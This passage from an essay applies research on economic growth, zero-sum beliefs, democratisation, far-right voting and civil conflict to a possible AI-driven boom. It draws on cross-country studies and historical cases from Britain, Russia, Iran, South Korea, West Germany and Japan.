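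They focused on ages 18 to 25 because, according to Time, social psychologists think people form their beliefs about society and the economy at that stage. Chinoy and colleagues used the first 20 years of life, which barely overlaps with that window. Both periods could matter, since people see how their family is doing as children and learn how hard it is to find work as young adults. If early adulthood matters more, Chinoy and colleagues' measure misses most of the relevant experience and may understate the effect of growth.

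These results don't show that unusually fast growth has the opposite effect of a recession. UCLA, where Giuliano works, describes the severe crises in the research as years when GDP shrank by 3%, and losing a first job may influence someone far more than getting a slightly better one. Believing in luck is also different from believing that life is zero-sum, since a lottery winner takes nothing from the neighbours. But both lines of research suggest that economic conditions in people's youth can influence their politics decades later. In the recession studies, young people who came of age in a slump also had less confidence in government, even though they wanted it to do more.

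This matters for AI because output could grow rapidly while hiring falls. Many young adults would then face recession-like conditions, even though GDP growth made the country look like a good place to come of age.

### How far attitudes might lag behind a boom

If people form their outlook mainly in childhood, a sudden boom would change public opinion very slowly. Suppose that growth speeds up permanently this year, each year of childhood counts equally, and nobody's outlook changes after age 20. Then the boom never changes a 40-year-old's outlook, and the first people to spend their whole childhood in it reach adulthood in 20 years. The table applies Chinoy and colleagues' slope to a population with equal numbers of adults at every age from 20 to 79.

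| Years since the boom began | Share of the full effect among adults | Change in average score, 4 extra points of growth | Change in average score, 28 extra points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | −0.001 | −0.004 |
| 20 | 17% | −0.002 | −0.02 |
| 40 | 50% | −0.007 | −0.05 |
| 80 | 100% | −0.015 | −0.10 |

The last column again extrapolates the slope far beyond the evidence, but the delay doesn't depend on the slope. After ten years of 30% growth, the economy would be about 14 times as large, but the average adult would have received only a twenty-fifth of whatever benefit comes from growing up in such an economy. Job losses and shifts in power would affect adults immediately.

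The lag could be even longer if families pass on their outlook. In Chinoy and colleagues' survey, people whose grandparents grew up in counties that had many immigrants between 1860 and 1920 see life as less zero-sum today, while those who grew up in counties where slavery was common in 1860 see it as more zero-sum.

Mistaken beliefs can also persist even when they harm the people who hold them. In *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews*, Gavrilets and Seabright (2025) built a mathematical model in which beliefs spread when the people who hold them do better. If people meet at random, accurate beliefs prevail. But if people mostly deal with others who think alike, or copy those around them, inaccurate beliefs can survive, and leaders can benefit from encouraging them. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) adds that treating a situation as zero-sum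 sometimes benefits a person even when everyone could gain, so zero-sum thinking may not disappear as opportunities grow.

The assumption that adults never change is probably too strong. Foster had seen villagers become more enterprising as their opportunities grew. In the British experiment, a few minutes of recollection and role-play produced a gap in zero-sum thinking about five times as large, in standard deviations, as the gap associated with four extra percentage points of growth throughout childhood. The effect may have faded within hours, and Balietti and Marino-Fages designed the exercise only to bring one way of thinking to mind briefly. But the result suggests that adults can think in either way, depending on what they have recently seen or heard.

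Chinoy and colleagues leave open whether shorter experiences in a person's own life have a lasting effect. If they do, a boom could make adults see life as less zero-sum within a few years, provided they think it benefits people like them. It is far from certain that they would think this of an AI boom. In a 2026 survey for the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, 51% of American workers expected the use of AI at work to benefit only or mostly owners and executives.

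## What records across countries show about growth, democracy, extremism and violence

Beliefs about whether life is zero-sum matter for social peace only if they affect how people vote, govern and fight. Researchers have spent decades comparing records of elections, coups and civil wars with economic data. More of this work concerns how rich a country is than how fast it is growing, and in a dictatorship the two can have opposite effects.

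### Why rich countries are mostly democracies

In 1959 the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued that democracy is more likely to last in a rich country than in a poor one. The correlation he noticed is strong. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, used income per person alone to guess whether a country was a democracy or a dictatorship in a given year, and were right 77% of the time, though always guessing "dictatorship" would have been right about 60% of the time. *Democracy, Development and the International System* reports a 91% success rate for the years before the First World War, but guessing was easier then because democracies were rarer.

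Lipset's correlation between wealth and democracy could arise because economic development brings down dictatorships. It could also arise if democracies begin for various reasons, such as a lost war or a dictator's death, but survive only where people are well off. To distinguish between these explanations, Przeworski and Limongi counted how often dictatorships gave way to democracies, and democracies to dictatorships, in 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. Their income figures are in 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

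| Income per person | Yearly chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy | Yearly chance that a democracy becomes a dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| $2,001–3,000 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| $3,001–4,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| $4,001–5,000 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| $5,001–6,000 | 6.4% | 0.9% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Over $7,000 | 3.3% | 0% |

The poorest democracies had a one-in-eight chance of collapsing each year. No democracy collapsed at an income above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975, and 32 democracies spent a total of 736 years above it. If we treat each year as independent, that record is still compatible with a risk of collapse of up to about 0.4% a year, or nearly 8% over twenty years.

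The figures for dictatorships rise and fall with no clear threshold, and Przeworski and Limongi concluded that development keeps democracies alive but does little to create them. They warned against reading too much into single success stories. Taiwan was poor in 1961, grew very fast and became a democracy in the 1990s. But if its dictatorship had faced a 2% chance each year of ending for reasons unrelated to the economy, it would have had even odds of ending by 1995.

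Their explanation for why rich democracies survive resembles Drexler's argument about abundance. People who are already comfortable gain less by seizing everything and take longer to rebuild what a civil war destroys.

Boix and Stokes (2003), in *Endogenous Democratization*, objected that this reasoning should apply to dictators as well. If people in a rich country lose less by sharing power and more by fighting for it, a dictator there should also be more willing to hold elections. They also thought the evidence from after 1950 was misleading because most countries that had grown rich by then were already democracies, which left few rich dictatorships to observe. The last row of the table relies on just 30 years of dictatorship and one transition.

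Boix and Stokes extended the data back to 1850 and found a much larger effect of income. Before 1925, a country's yearly chance of becoming a democracy rose from almost zero at an income of $1,000 to more than 20% at $3,500. After 1945 income made far less difference, partly because the Soviet Union prevented fairly rich countries in Eastern Europe from democratising. Leaving out the countries under Soviet control roughly doubled the estimated effect for that period. Epstein et al. added a category for partial democracies in *Democratic Transitions* and also found evidence that development encourages democracy.

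### Comparing each country with itself

These analyses still rely heavily on differences between countries. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but their histories differ in so many ways that we can't conclude Colombia would become more democratic by getting richer. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (*Income and Democracy*, 2008) tried to remove the effect of such differences with a fixed-effects analysis. They followed 150 countries from 1960 to 2000, at five-year intervals, and scored each country's political rights from 0 to 1.

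Without country fixed effects, the coefficient on the logarithm of income was 0.072, with a standard error of 0.010. Adding them, so that each country was compared only with itself, reduced the coefficient to 0.010, with a standard error of 0.035. The coefficient measures the effect over five years, but the effect builds up because democracy tends to persist. In the long run, doubling a country's income would raise its democracy score by about 0.17 on the first estimate and 0.01 on the second. For comparison, the gap between the scores of the United States and Colombia was about 0.5.

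Acemoglu and colleagues also used two instrumental variables, past savings rates and the incomes of a country's trading partners, and again found no sign that income causes democracy. Countries that grew more during the twentieth century also did not move further toward democracy than others. Over 500 years, however, income and democracy did rise together. They think this is because some countries took a path centuries ago that led to both. In former colonies, for example, the kind of rule Europeans set up influenced both later growth and politics.

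The near-zero estimate of 0.010 doesn't rule out an effect, because two standard errors on either side give a range from −0.06 to 0.08, which includes the original 0.072. The evidence is clearer in a simpler analysis that ignores how democratic the country was five years earlier. Adding fixed effects there lowers the coefficient from 0.233 to 0.054, and the range around the lower figure stops at about 0.15, well below 0.233. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* makes the stronger objection that the method was bound to produce insignificant results, and that a small change to it reveals a large effect of income.

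*Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (Treisman 2014) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It keeps the same basic model, including the fixed effects, but uses data from 1820 to 2008 and covers only countries that were not yet democracies, since a country with a perfect democracy score can't improve. Income made almost no difference from one year to the next, but a large difference over steps of ten to twenty years. With twenty-year steps, doubling a country's income raised its eventual score by about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

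Treisman thinks the delay occurs because dictators rarely reform once they have settled in. Under Francisco Franco, Spain's income per person quadrupled while the regime remained brutal. Spain became a full democracy within a few years of his death in 1975. Treisman lists 21 dictators under whom income per person rose above $6,000 (in 1990 dollars). In the ten years after they left office, their countries' democracy scores rose by an average of 8.1 points on a 21-point scale, compared with 1.1 for non-democracies in general.

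Income can't have caused all of that. The list includes Hitler, and the Allies occupied Germany after his death. It also includes the rulers of Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, which became free when Soviet control ended. But without those four cases the average is still about 6.

Treisman's best evidence comes from about 100 dictators who died of natural causes in office, because politics has little influence on when that happens. Ten years after the death, countries with an income of $10,000 per person had improved by 0.19 more on the 0-to-1 democracy scale than countries with $1,000. Income made no difference where the dictator stayed in power for the whole decade.

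### Growth helps whoever is in power

Przeworski and Limongi also tested Olson's and Huntington's claim that rapid growth is destabilising. They found that democracies collapsed in 1.6% of years following growth and 5.2% of years following a fall in income. The table, calculated from their counts, shows the same pattern at every level of income.

| Income per person | Democracies that collapsed after incomes fell or stood still | Democracies that collapsed after incomes grew |
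|---|---|---|
| Up to $2,000 | 12 in 107 years (11%) | 11 in 210 years (5%) |
| $2,001–6,000 | 6 in 120 years (5%) | 9 in 434 years (2%) |
| Over $6,000 | 1 in 136 years (0.7%) | 0 in 604 years (0%) |

A single bad year raised the risk, regardless of growth in earlier years. This counts against Davies's view that a slump is most dangerous after a long boom.

There is less evidence on very fast growth. Each year, 1.3% of democracies growing by more than 5% a year collapsed, compared with 1.7% of those growing more slowly. But the 1.3% rate implies only about five collapses in 380 country-years of fast growth, which is too few to show that fast growth is safer than slow growth. So few collapses do make it unlikely that fast growth is nearly as dangerous as a slump.

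Dictatorships were also less likely to become democracies when incomes were growing, at a rate of 1.8% a year compared with 2.6% when incomes were flat or falling. Treisman likewise finds that faster growth helps both dictators and democratic leaders stay in office. Growth therefore creates a dilemma for a dictator, because it prolongs his own rule but makes the country richer and so more likely to democratise after he has gone.

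However, these figures don't prove that slumps bring governments down. Investors may flee a country because they expect a coup, and the economy would then shrink before the government fell. Several economists have therefore studied slumps caused by the weather.

*Do output contractions trigger democratic change?* (Burke and Leigh, 2010) studied 154 countries between 1963 and 2007, using rainfall, temperature and commodity prices as instrumental variables for growth. It found that faster growth makes a move towards democracy less likely in the short run. Good Authority's *Drought and Democratization* (2010) reports Burke and Leigh's estimate that when growth in an autocracy is six percentage points lower for a year, the chance of major democratic reform in the next year rises by eight percentage points.

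*Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (Brückner and Ciccone, 2011) covers only the years 1980 to 2004 in sub-Saharan Africa, where many people live by farming and a drought lowers national income. A temporary 1% drop in income raised a dictatorship's chance of becoming a democracy by 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 3.6% a year. Madagascar, for instance, held free elections after a severe drought in 1990. Brückner and Ciccone found no clear effect in countries with small farming sectors, where rainfall also had little effect on income.

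They explain the result with a theory by Acemoglu and James Robinson. A farmer whose crop has failed gives up little by going to the capital to protest. The ruler could offer him cheap food, but both know the offer may end once the rains return and the protesters go back to their fields. So the protesters demand something harder to reverse, such as free elections. This is the same commitment problem that Fearon described between states, but here it leads to democracy.

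Rain might also affect politics directly, for example if floods block the roads and stop people from gathering to protest. A drought would then help protesters whatever happened to the harvest. *Democratic Tipping Points* (Ciccone and Ismailov, 2020) provides good evidence against this explanation. In the 32 most agricultural countries in its data, both too much and too little rain hurt crops, and dictatorships were more likely to become democracies in both cases. If blocked roads were the explanation, dictatorships should have been less likely to become democracies in very wet years.

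Ciccone and Ismailov also found that the effect outlasts the bad harvest. A typical shortfall in rain cut farm output by about 1% and made a dictatorship one to two percentage points more likely to become a democracy in the short run. Ten years later, long after farm output had recovered, the country was two to three percentage points more likely to be a democracy.

These findings fit poorly with Friedman's expectation that countries liberalise when living standards rise and stop when they stagnate. He could reply that one bad harvest is too brief to count, because his argument is about longer periods. But brief losses have led to lasting reforms, and Acemoglu and Robinson's theory attributes those reforms to a ruler's fear of revolt, whereas Friedman expected reforms to come from people feeling secure enough to be generous. Treisman's long-run result is closer to Friedman's prediction, but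 it depends on how rich a country has become. This fits Cowen's argument better than Friedman's claim that the experience of getting richer is what matters.

Friedman's view fits the evidence better in countries that are already democracies, where growth helps protect democracy and slumps endanger it. An AI boom might therefore strengthen democratic governments in some places and dictatorships in others. Readers who count stability as cooperation might welcome both effects, but those who care about liberalisation would not.

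### Far-right votes and hate crime

Collapse is a remote danger in rich democracies, and Friedman was more worried that their politics would become intolerant. Like Friedman, Brückner and Grüner (2010) argue in *Economic growth and the rise of political extremism* that support for extreme parties should depend on how fast incomes are growing, not on how high they are. Across 16 European countries, they found that a one-point fall in growth raised the extreme right's vote share by up to one percentage point. They found no clear effect on the extreme left. In VoxEU's *Global crisis and political extremism*, they write that their results support Friedman.

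Slower growth has a modest effect on the far-right vote. If growth fell from 2% to zero, a far-right party with 8% of the vote might rise to 10%. Brückner and Grüner think extreme parties are unlikely to win majorities in rich countries without an extreme fall in growth.

Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2016), in *Going to Extremes*, studied more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average, which would take a party from 10% to 13%. Neither ordinary recessions nor other severe economic shocks had a comparable effect, which is hard to explain if slow growth alone drives voters to the far right. One possible reason is that people blame bankers and politicians for a banking crisis, particularly if the government then rescues the banks. Hirschman similarly thought that people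 tolerate bad luck much better than favouritism.

National growth figures can also hide local hardship. EconPol's *Economic Causes for the Rise of Populism* reports that in Germany, a one-percentage-point rise in the share of households below the poverty line is associated with a half-point rise in the extreme right's vote share in federal elections. A boom that left more households poor could therefore help extreme-right parties even if it raised average income.

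Money isn't the only reason people vote for far-right parties. Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far right political parties* (2025) describes the economic and cultural causes of far-right support as deeply intertwined. If part of the cause is a fear of losing status, growth may not reduce that support much, because it can't raise everyone's rank.

The link between the economy and violence against minorities is weaker still. In 1940 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Robert Sears reported that lynchings in the American South had been more common when the cotton economy was doing badly. Green, Glaser and Rich (1998), in *From Lynching to Gay Bashing*, found that this pattern weakened when they extended the data into the Great Depression. They also found no clear connection between unemployment and hate crimes in New York City from 1987 to 1995. They suspected that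 hard times lead to attacks mainly when political leaders or organisations direct people's anger at a minority.

Hate crime is also a poor measure of general prejudice, since very few people commit it. Slow growth could make millions of people slightly less tolerant without creating many more attackers. But Friedman counts violence by groups such as the Klan as evidence for his theory. These results are a reason to look for organisers, as well as stagnant incomes, behind such violence.

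### Rain, prices and civil war

Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, were among the first to use rainfall to study how growth affects war. They found that in 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999, a drop in growth of five percentage points made civil conflict about 50% more likely the following year. Bad harvests may therefore lead to both civil war and democracy in the same part of the world. Both outcomes are possible because people with little to lose can join a rebel army or a protest, and a ruler may respond with concessions or force.

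Antonio Ciccone, who co-authored both papers on rainfall and democracy, criticised the original study of rainfall and conflict for using the change in rainfall from one year to the next. If a region that normally gets 1,000 millimetres of rain gets 1,300 one year and 1,000 the next, its rainfall has dropped by 23%, but it isn't having a drought. Ciccone argued that the original result came largely from such unusually wet years, and that newer data showed no clear relationship between rainfall and conflict.

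Miguel and Satyanath replied that slow growth still led to conflict when they used the amount of rainfall instead of the change in rainfall. They also pointed out that rainfall became a poor predictor of African growth after 2000, so the newer data could not settle the question. Their defence is reasonable, but the claim then rests on data from one continent over about twenty years. Other economists added world commodity prices to the rainfall data and found that low growth made civil war more likely in countries without democratic institutions but had no effect in democracies.

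*Economic Shocks and Conflict* (Bazzi and Blattman, 2014) tested the idea on developing countries more widely. It used changes in the world prices of each country's exports, which most exporters can't control. These changes had no effect on whether new conflicts broke out, even when they were large and the country was already at high risk. But rising prices did seem to make existing wars slightly shorter and less deadly. Extra income may therefore help more with ending wars than with preventing them.

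Such averages can also hide opposite effects. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, compared towns in Colombia during its civil war. When the world price of coffee fell sharply in the 1990s, violence rose more in towns that grew a lot of coffee. When the price of oil rose, violence increased more in towns that produced oil.

A boom can reduce or increase violence in a region, depending on whether the money reaches people as wages or collects where armed groups can seize it. Coffee needs many workers, so a higher price raises wages and makes joining an armed group less attractive. Oil needs few workers, so a higher price mostly brings money to companies and local governments, where armed groups can extort or steal it.

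AI would resemble coffee in this respect if it raised most people's wages, but it would be more like oil if nearly all the income went to the owners of computers and the governments that tax them. An armed gang can't easily make money from a data centre, but control of the state would then become much more valuable, which could make politics more violent in a country with weak courts and elections.

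Civil wars are rare, so researchers have also asked people whether they would support a revolt. MacCulloch and Pezzini (2010), in *The Roles of Freedom, Growth, and Religion in the Taste for Revolution*, used surveys that asked more than 100,000 people in about 60 countries whether society should change radically through revolutionary action. Fewer people said yes when their country's economy was growing faster, and when they had more political freedom. This fits Knutsen's finding that revolutions are more common when short-term growth is low. Saying yes to an interviewer is easy, though, and the surveys don't show how many of these people would take part in a revolt.

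### Why a boom may not be a slump in reverse

Most of the best evidence concerns economic losses. A drought or a banking crisis is sudden and obviously harmful, so researchers can compare politics before and after. They have no equally good natural experiment for a decade of unusually fast growth. Many analyses fit a single straight line to good and bad years, which assumes that an extra point of growth helps as much as a lost point hurts.

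That assumption fails at very high growth rates. By Brückner and Grüner's largest estimate, raising growth from 2% to 30% would cut the far right's vote share by 28 percentage points, which is more than most far-right parties receive. The benefit must level off at some point, but the data don't show where. Funke and colleagues' results suggest that even moderate changes in growth may have little effect on support for the far right unless there is a financial crisis.

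In these records, countries that grew by more than 5% a year after 1950 were often catching up with richer ones, using machines and methods that others had already invented. Many were moving farmers into factories that badly needed workers. If AI brought similar GDP growth by replacing workers, people would experience it very differently.

Olson, Huntington and Polanyi worried about how quickly people's lives are uprooted, which GDP growth measures poorly. So while Przeworski and Limongi's result is good evidence against the claim that fast growth usually topples governments, it doesn't show that rapid upheaval in people's lives is harmless.

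Even a reliable average would not explain why some countries stayed calm during fast growth. The American Interest argues that the pace of growth mattered less than the rules around it. In its account, Victorian Britain was calmer than Germany because it industrialised under well-understood rules at home and abroad. Japan and West Germany grew even faster after 1945 and stayed stable, under rules that the Allies had largely imposed. To test that explanation, we have to look at the institutions individual countries had before their booms began.

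## Six societies that changed fast, and what decided the outcome

A government's institutions are easier to judge in a single country than in an average of many. The six cases of fast change here are Britain, Russia, Iran, South Korea, China, and West Germany and Japan together. West Germany and Japan count as one case because the victors of the Second World War rewrote the political rules in both before their booms began.

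The table shows how fast each economy grew and how quickly people left farming, a rough measure of how many had to change their way of life. The British growth rates come from *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020), and the Russian figures from *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich 2012). Most of the other figures are rounded.

| Case | Growth of output per year | Share of workers on the land | Fall in that share per year |
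|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1780–1850 | 1.2%, rising to 2.3% | 36% (1801) to 22% (1851) | 0.3 points |
| Russia, 1885–1914 | 3.25% | still 77% in 1913 | at most 0.8 points |
| Iran, 1963–1976 | 10% | 47% (1966) to 34% (1976) | 1.3 points |
| South Korea, 1961–1987 | 9% | 63% (1963) to 22% (1987) | 1.7 points |
| West Germany, 1950–1973 | 6% | 25% to 7% | 0.8 points |
| Japan, 1950–1973 | 9% | 48% to 13% | 1.5 points |
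| China since 1978 | 9% | 70% (1978) to 23% (2023) | 1.0 points |

Russia's last figure is an upper limit because it assumes that every worker worked on the land in 1885. The figures also don't show whether people who left farms were escaping or were evicted.

### Britain: lagging wages, riots and reform

*Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) reports that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, who wrote in the 1840s that industrialists were growing rich on workers' misery. On these figures, workers' share of national income would have fallen by nearly a quarter (1.12/1.46 = 0.77). Allen argues that new technology made capital more profitable, and that wages caught up once owners had reinvested enough of their profits to build up the capital the new methods needed. From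 1840 to 1900, too late for anyone who had started work in 1790, wages rose by 123% and output per worker by 90%.

Crafts thinks the pause was much milder. With newer estimates of GDP, output per worker rose by 38% over the same sixty years and real earnings by 21%, and two other recent estimates put the rise in earnings at 35% and 47%. Crafts also finds that workers' share of national income hardly changed. Real earnings could rise more slowly than output per worker without reducing that share because employers and workers faced different prices. Cotton cloth was getting cheaper much faster than the things workers bought, so a mill owner had to sell more cloth to pay a wage that bought only slightly more than before. By this account, industrialists' growing share came from landowners, whose rents fell from 22% of national income in 1770 to 12.5% in 1840.

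Either way, most workers' lives improved very slowly, and some people were ruined. Handloom weavers did well at first, because machines had made yarn cheap while weaving was still done by hand. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, then fell back to 75 by 1830 as power looms spread. Their number in Britain fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Output per worker was growing by only about 0.3% a year when their pay collapsed, so technology can wipe out a trade even in an economy that is barely growing.

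Textile workers known as Luddites began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire in 1811, and the movement spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire the next year. According to the National Archives' *Record revealed*, the government sent troops and made machine-breaking a capital crime, and the authorities at York hanged 17 men in January 1813.

Farm labourers caused far more trouble in 1830. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) studies the "Captain Swing" riots, which included more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. Labourers had earned up to half their winter income by threshing, or beating grain out of its husks. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer workers.

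Caprettini and Voth used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had the machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a machine and 13.6% of those without. Farmers may have avoided machines where labourers were already restless, which would hide part of the effect, so the researchers used soil as an instrumental variable. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on light soil. Parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines and fewer riots, though before 1830 they had been no calmer than other parishes.

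This method gives an estimate of about 6.5 more riots for each extra machine, which can't be literally true. The average parish had 0.06 recorded machines, so machines would have caused about 0.4 riots per parish, but only 0.31 took place. The estimate is probably too high because most machines left no record. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements. Each recorded machine therefore stands for several real ones, so the study is better evidence that machines caused riots than of how many they caused.

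Machines led to fewer riots where labourers had other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. It was also weaker where landlords had enclosed less of the common land, so that villagers could still keep a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these comparisons suggestive, because the soil method doesn't work in such small samples. The comparisons do fit Polanyi's idea that what matters is whether people lose work faster than they can find it.

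Welfare might also have helped. Voth told the American Economic Association that unrest becomes much more likely when nobody supports the people a technology displaces. Strain notes in *How much AI-driven productivity growth do we want?* that eighteenth-century Britain lacked today's safety nets. Britain did have poor relief, but by 1830 that system was overstretched.

Soldiers put down the Swing riots, and a special court passed 252 death sentences. But the riots also changed how people voted. At most 3% of the English had the vote in 1830, and apart from Liverpool the big new industrial cities had no seats in Parliament. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Constituencies with more riots nearby swung further towards pro-reform candidates in the 1831 election. Aidt and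 Franck's lowest estimate is that the riots account for about half of the reformers' gains.

MPs had other motives besides fear of revolution. The reform bill had passed its first major vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301. In *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) found that peaceful campaigning influenced how MPs voted that day, but violence in the countryside did not. Some MPs also expected their counties to gain seats.

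The Great Reform Act of 1832 gave seats to the industrial cities and the vote to townspeople with homes worth at least £10 a year. It raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. The labourers who had rioted did not get the vote, but many of the newly prosperous did, whom Olson expected to cause trouble if they had money and no power. In 1846 Parliament scrapped the tariffs that had kept bread expensive. When revolutions broke out across Europe in 1848, Britain's Chartists, who wanted the vote for all men, held a mass meeting in London, handed in a petition and mostly went home.

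Repression may have helped as much as reform. Britain had also won its long war against France in 1815, so its army was intact and obeyed orders.

### Russia: growth, then a lost war

Russia was one of Europe's fastest-growing economies between 1885 and 1914, and average incomes rose by more than 60%. But its population grew by 1.6% a year, according to the encyclopedia article *Economic Growth, Imperial*, so output per person rose by only about 1.7% a year. Farming grew nearly as fast as the rest of the economy, and most Russians still worked on the land. Before the war, real wages stagnated in Moscow's factories and did better in St Petersburg's, yet the revolution began in St Petersburg.

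Olson suggested that the unrest that ended in the revolutions of 1917 may have been related to Russia's industrial take-off. The timing doesn't fit very well, because nearly all the growth came before 1905. That year the economy fell into a severe slump, workers and peasants revolted, and Japan destroyed most of a Russian fleet. Tsar Nicholas II had to concede an elected parliament, the Duma. This looks more like Davies's pattern of a long rise followed by a sharp fall, although the revolt itself must have deepened the slump.

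The economy grew again from 1909, and strikes returned after a pause. A partisan 1913 article on the Marxists Internet Archive counts 4,388 strikes over pay and conditions in 1905, 214 in 1910 and 702 in 1912. Political strikes also spread after troops shot striking gold miners in Siberia in 1912. Factory inspectors counted 3,493 strikes of all kinds in the first seven months of 1914, according to Albert (2014), in *Labour Movements, Trade Unions and Strikes (Russian Empire)*.

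Workers had few other ways to press their demands. Trade unions had been legal since 1906, but they needed official approval for their rules, and fewer than 5% of industrial workers belonged to one. The historian Kowalski writes that the tsar was meanwhile turning educated liberals against him too, by going back on his promises of 1905 and trying to weaken the Duma.

Then the First World War stopped nearly all the strikes. Inspectors recorded only 41 in the last five months of 1914. Strikes resumed in 1915 after the army's defeats, and skilled metalworkers called most of those in Petrograd, as St Petersburg was now called. These workers were rather well paid, and wartime price rises had hurt them less than most. That supports Olson, who thought people who were rising economically could be as rebellious as those who were falling.

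Falling incomes alone do not explain the revolution that followed. Harrison and Markevich estimate that by 1917 average income was at most 20% below its pre-war level, a smaller drop than in France or Germany. The government's bigger problem was feeding the cities. It printed money to pay for the war, and by 1916 prices were rising by 5.8% a month, fast enough to double in about a year. Factories were making shells instead of cloth and tools, so peasants had little to buy and stopped selling their grain. In February 1917 women workers in Petrograd marched against the food shortages. Their protest grew into a general strike, soldiers joined it, and the tsar abdicated a week after the march.

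Defeat in war explains Russia's revolution at least as well as growth does. Revolutions also overthrew the rulers of Germany and Austria-Hungary when those countries lost the war in 1918, though their economies and institutions were very different from Russia's. France, which won, kept its government. The strikes of 1914 might have led to revolution in Russia without a war, but the tsar had survived a bigger wave of strikes in 1905.

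### Iran: an oil boom and a sudden stop

Iran grew about three times as fast as tsarist Russia. In 1963 the shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, launched a programme that broke up large estates, built factories and sent teachers into the villages. Many tenants received land, but often too little to live on, and most hired labourers got none. Millions of people moved to the cities, and Tehran grew from about 2.7 million in 1966 to 4.5 million in 1976.

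Oil prices quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, and the shah of Iran spent the oil revenue faster than the economy could absorb it. Rents soared, and by 1977 inflation was about 25%. The shah blamed profiteers and sent inspectors, many of them students, into the bazaars to enforce price controls. Courts fined or jailed thousands of shopkeepers. In 1977 a new prime minister cut spending to bring down inflation. Construction slowed, and many migrants from the villages lost their jobs.

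Iran's long boom and sudden stop fit the pattern Davies's theory requires, but other countries went through worse downturns and kept their governments. Iran itself had been through a recession in the early 1960s, and when protests broke out in June 1963, troops ended them within days.

By 1978 the opposition was far broader. The shah had merged the legal political parties into one in 1975, and workers couldn't form independent unions, so mosques and bazaars were the main places where people could organise. Shopkeepers whom the inspectors had humiliated helped to pay for the protests. When soldiers killed demonstrators, mourners marched forty days later, when Shia custom calls for commemorating the dead, and more people often died at those marches. In the autumn the oil workers went on strike, and the government lost most of its income. The shah left in January 1979, and the army declared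 itself neutral in February.

The shah's own behaviour may have mattered as much as the economy. He kept his cancer secret, and he switched between concessions and martial law, which encouraged his opponents without satisfying them. Religion gave the protesters a leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, and a reason to risk their lives that was unrelated to economic growth. Oil wealth had also let the shah govern without taxing many Iranians or seeking their consent. The Islamic Republic soon banned and executed its own opponents, so the revolution did not bring liberalisation.

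### South Korea: protest in a slump, democracy in a boom

South Koreans left farming faster than people in any of the other cases. General Park Chung-hee took power in a coup in 1961 and pushed companies to export. The gains from growth spread widely, partly because factories were hiring almost continuously and an earlier land reform had given most farm families their own fields. But workers put in very long hours, and the government controlled the unions.

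South Korea went through two political crises eight years apart, with the economy in opposite states. In August 1979, women from a wig factory that was closing down staged a sit-in at the main opposition party's headquarters. Police stormed the building and a worker died. The government then expelled the party's leader from parliament, which set off riots in his home region, and in October President Park Chung-hee's intelligence chief shot him dead. In 1980, output fell for the first time in more than twenty years. Citizens of Gwangju rose against the new military ruler, Chun Doo-hwan, but his troops killed well over a hundred of them and the dictatorship survived.

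In June 1987 South Korea's economy was growing by about 12% a year. Police had tortured a student to death, and President Chun Doo-hwan had refused to allow a direct presidential election. Hundreds of thousands of people protested, including many office workers who had benefited from the boom, and Chun agreed to one within three weeks. Democracy brought higher wages, but also more open conflict at first, as workers used their new freedom to strike. The number of labor disputes rose from 276 in 1986 to more than 3,700 in 1987.

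Davies's theory fits 1980 but not 1987. Treisman's finding that growth helps dictators stay in power didn't hold here either, though his argument that growth prepares a country for democracy in the long run did. Chun had other reasons to compromise. Seoul was due to host the 1988 Olympics, and the United States, which kept troops in the country, had warned him not to use the army. His side also thought it could win an election, and it did, because the opposition ran two candidates.

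### West Germany and Japan: fast growth after defeat

Japan grew as fast as South Korea, and its people left farming almost as fast, but its constitution survived without a serious challenge. The same was true of West Germany, which also had to absorb about eight million Germans expelled from eastern Europe.

Both countries began by settling some of the hardest questions about who owned what. Under the American occupation, Japan's government bought land from landlords and sold it cheaply to their tenants, which cut the share of farmland under tenancy from nearly half to about a tenth. In 1952 West Germany imposed a levy on people whose property had survived the war and used the money to compensate those who had lost theirs. Its coal and steel workers gained half the seats on their companies' supervisory boards. Unemployment there fell from about 11% in 1950 to around 1% by 1960, so people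 who lost one job could usually find another.

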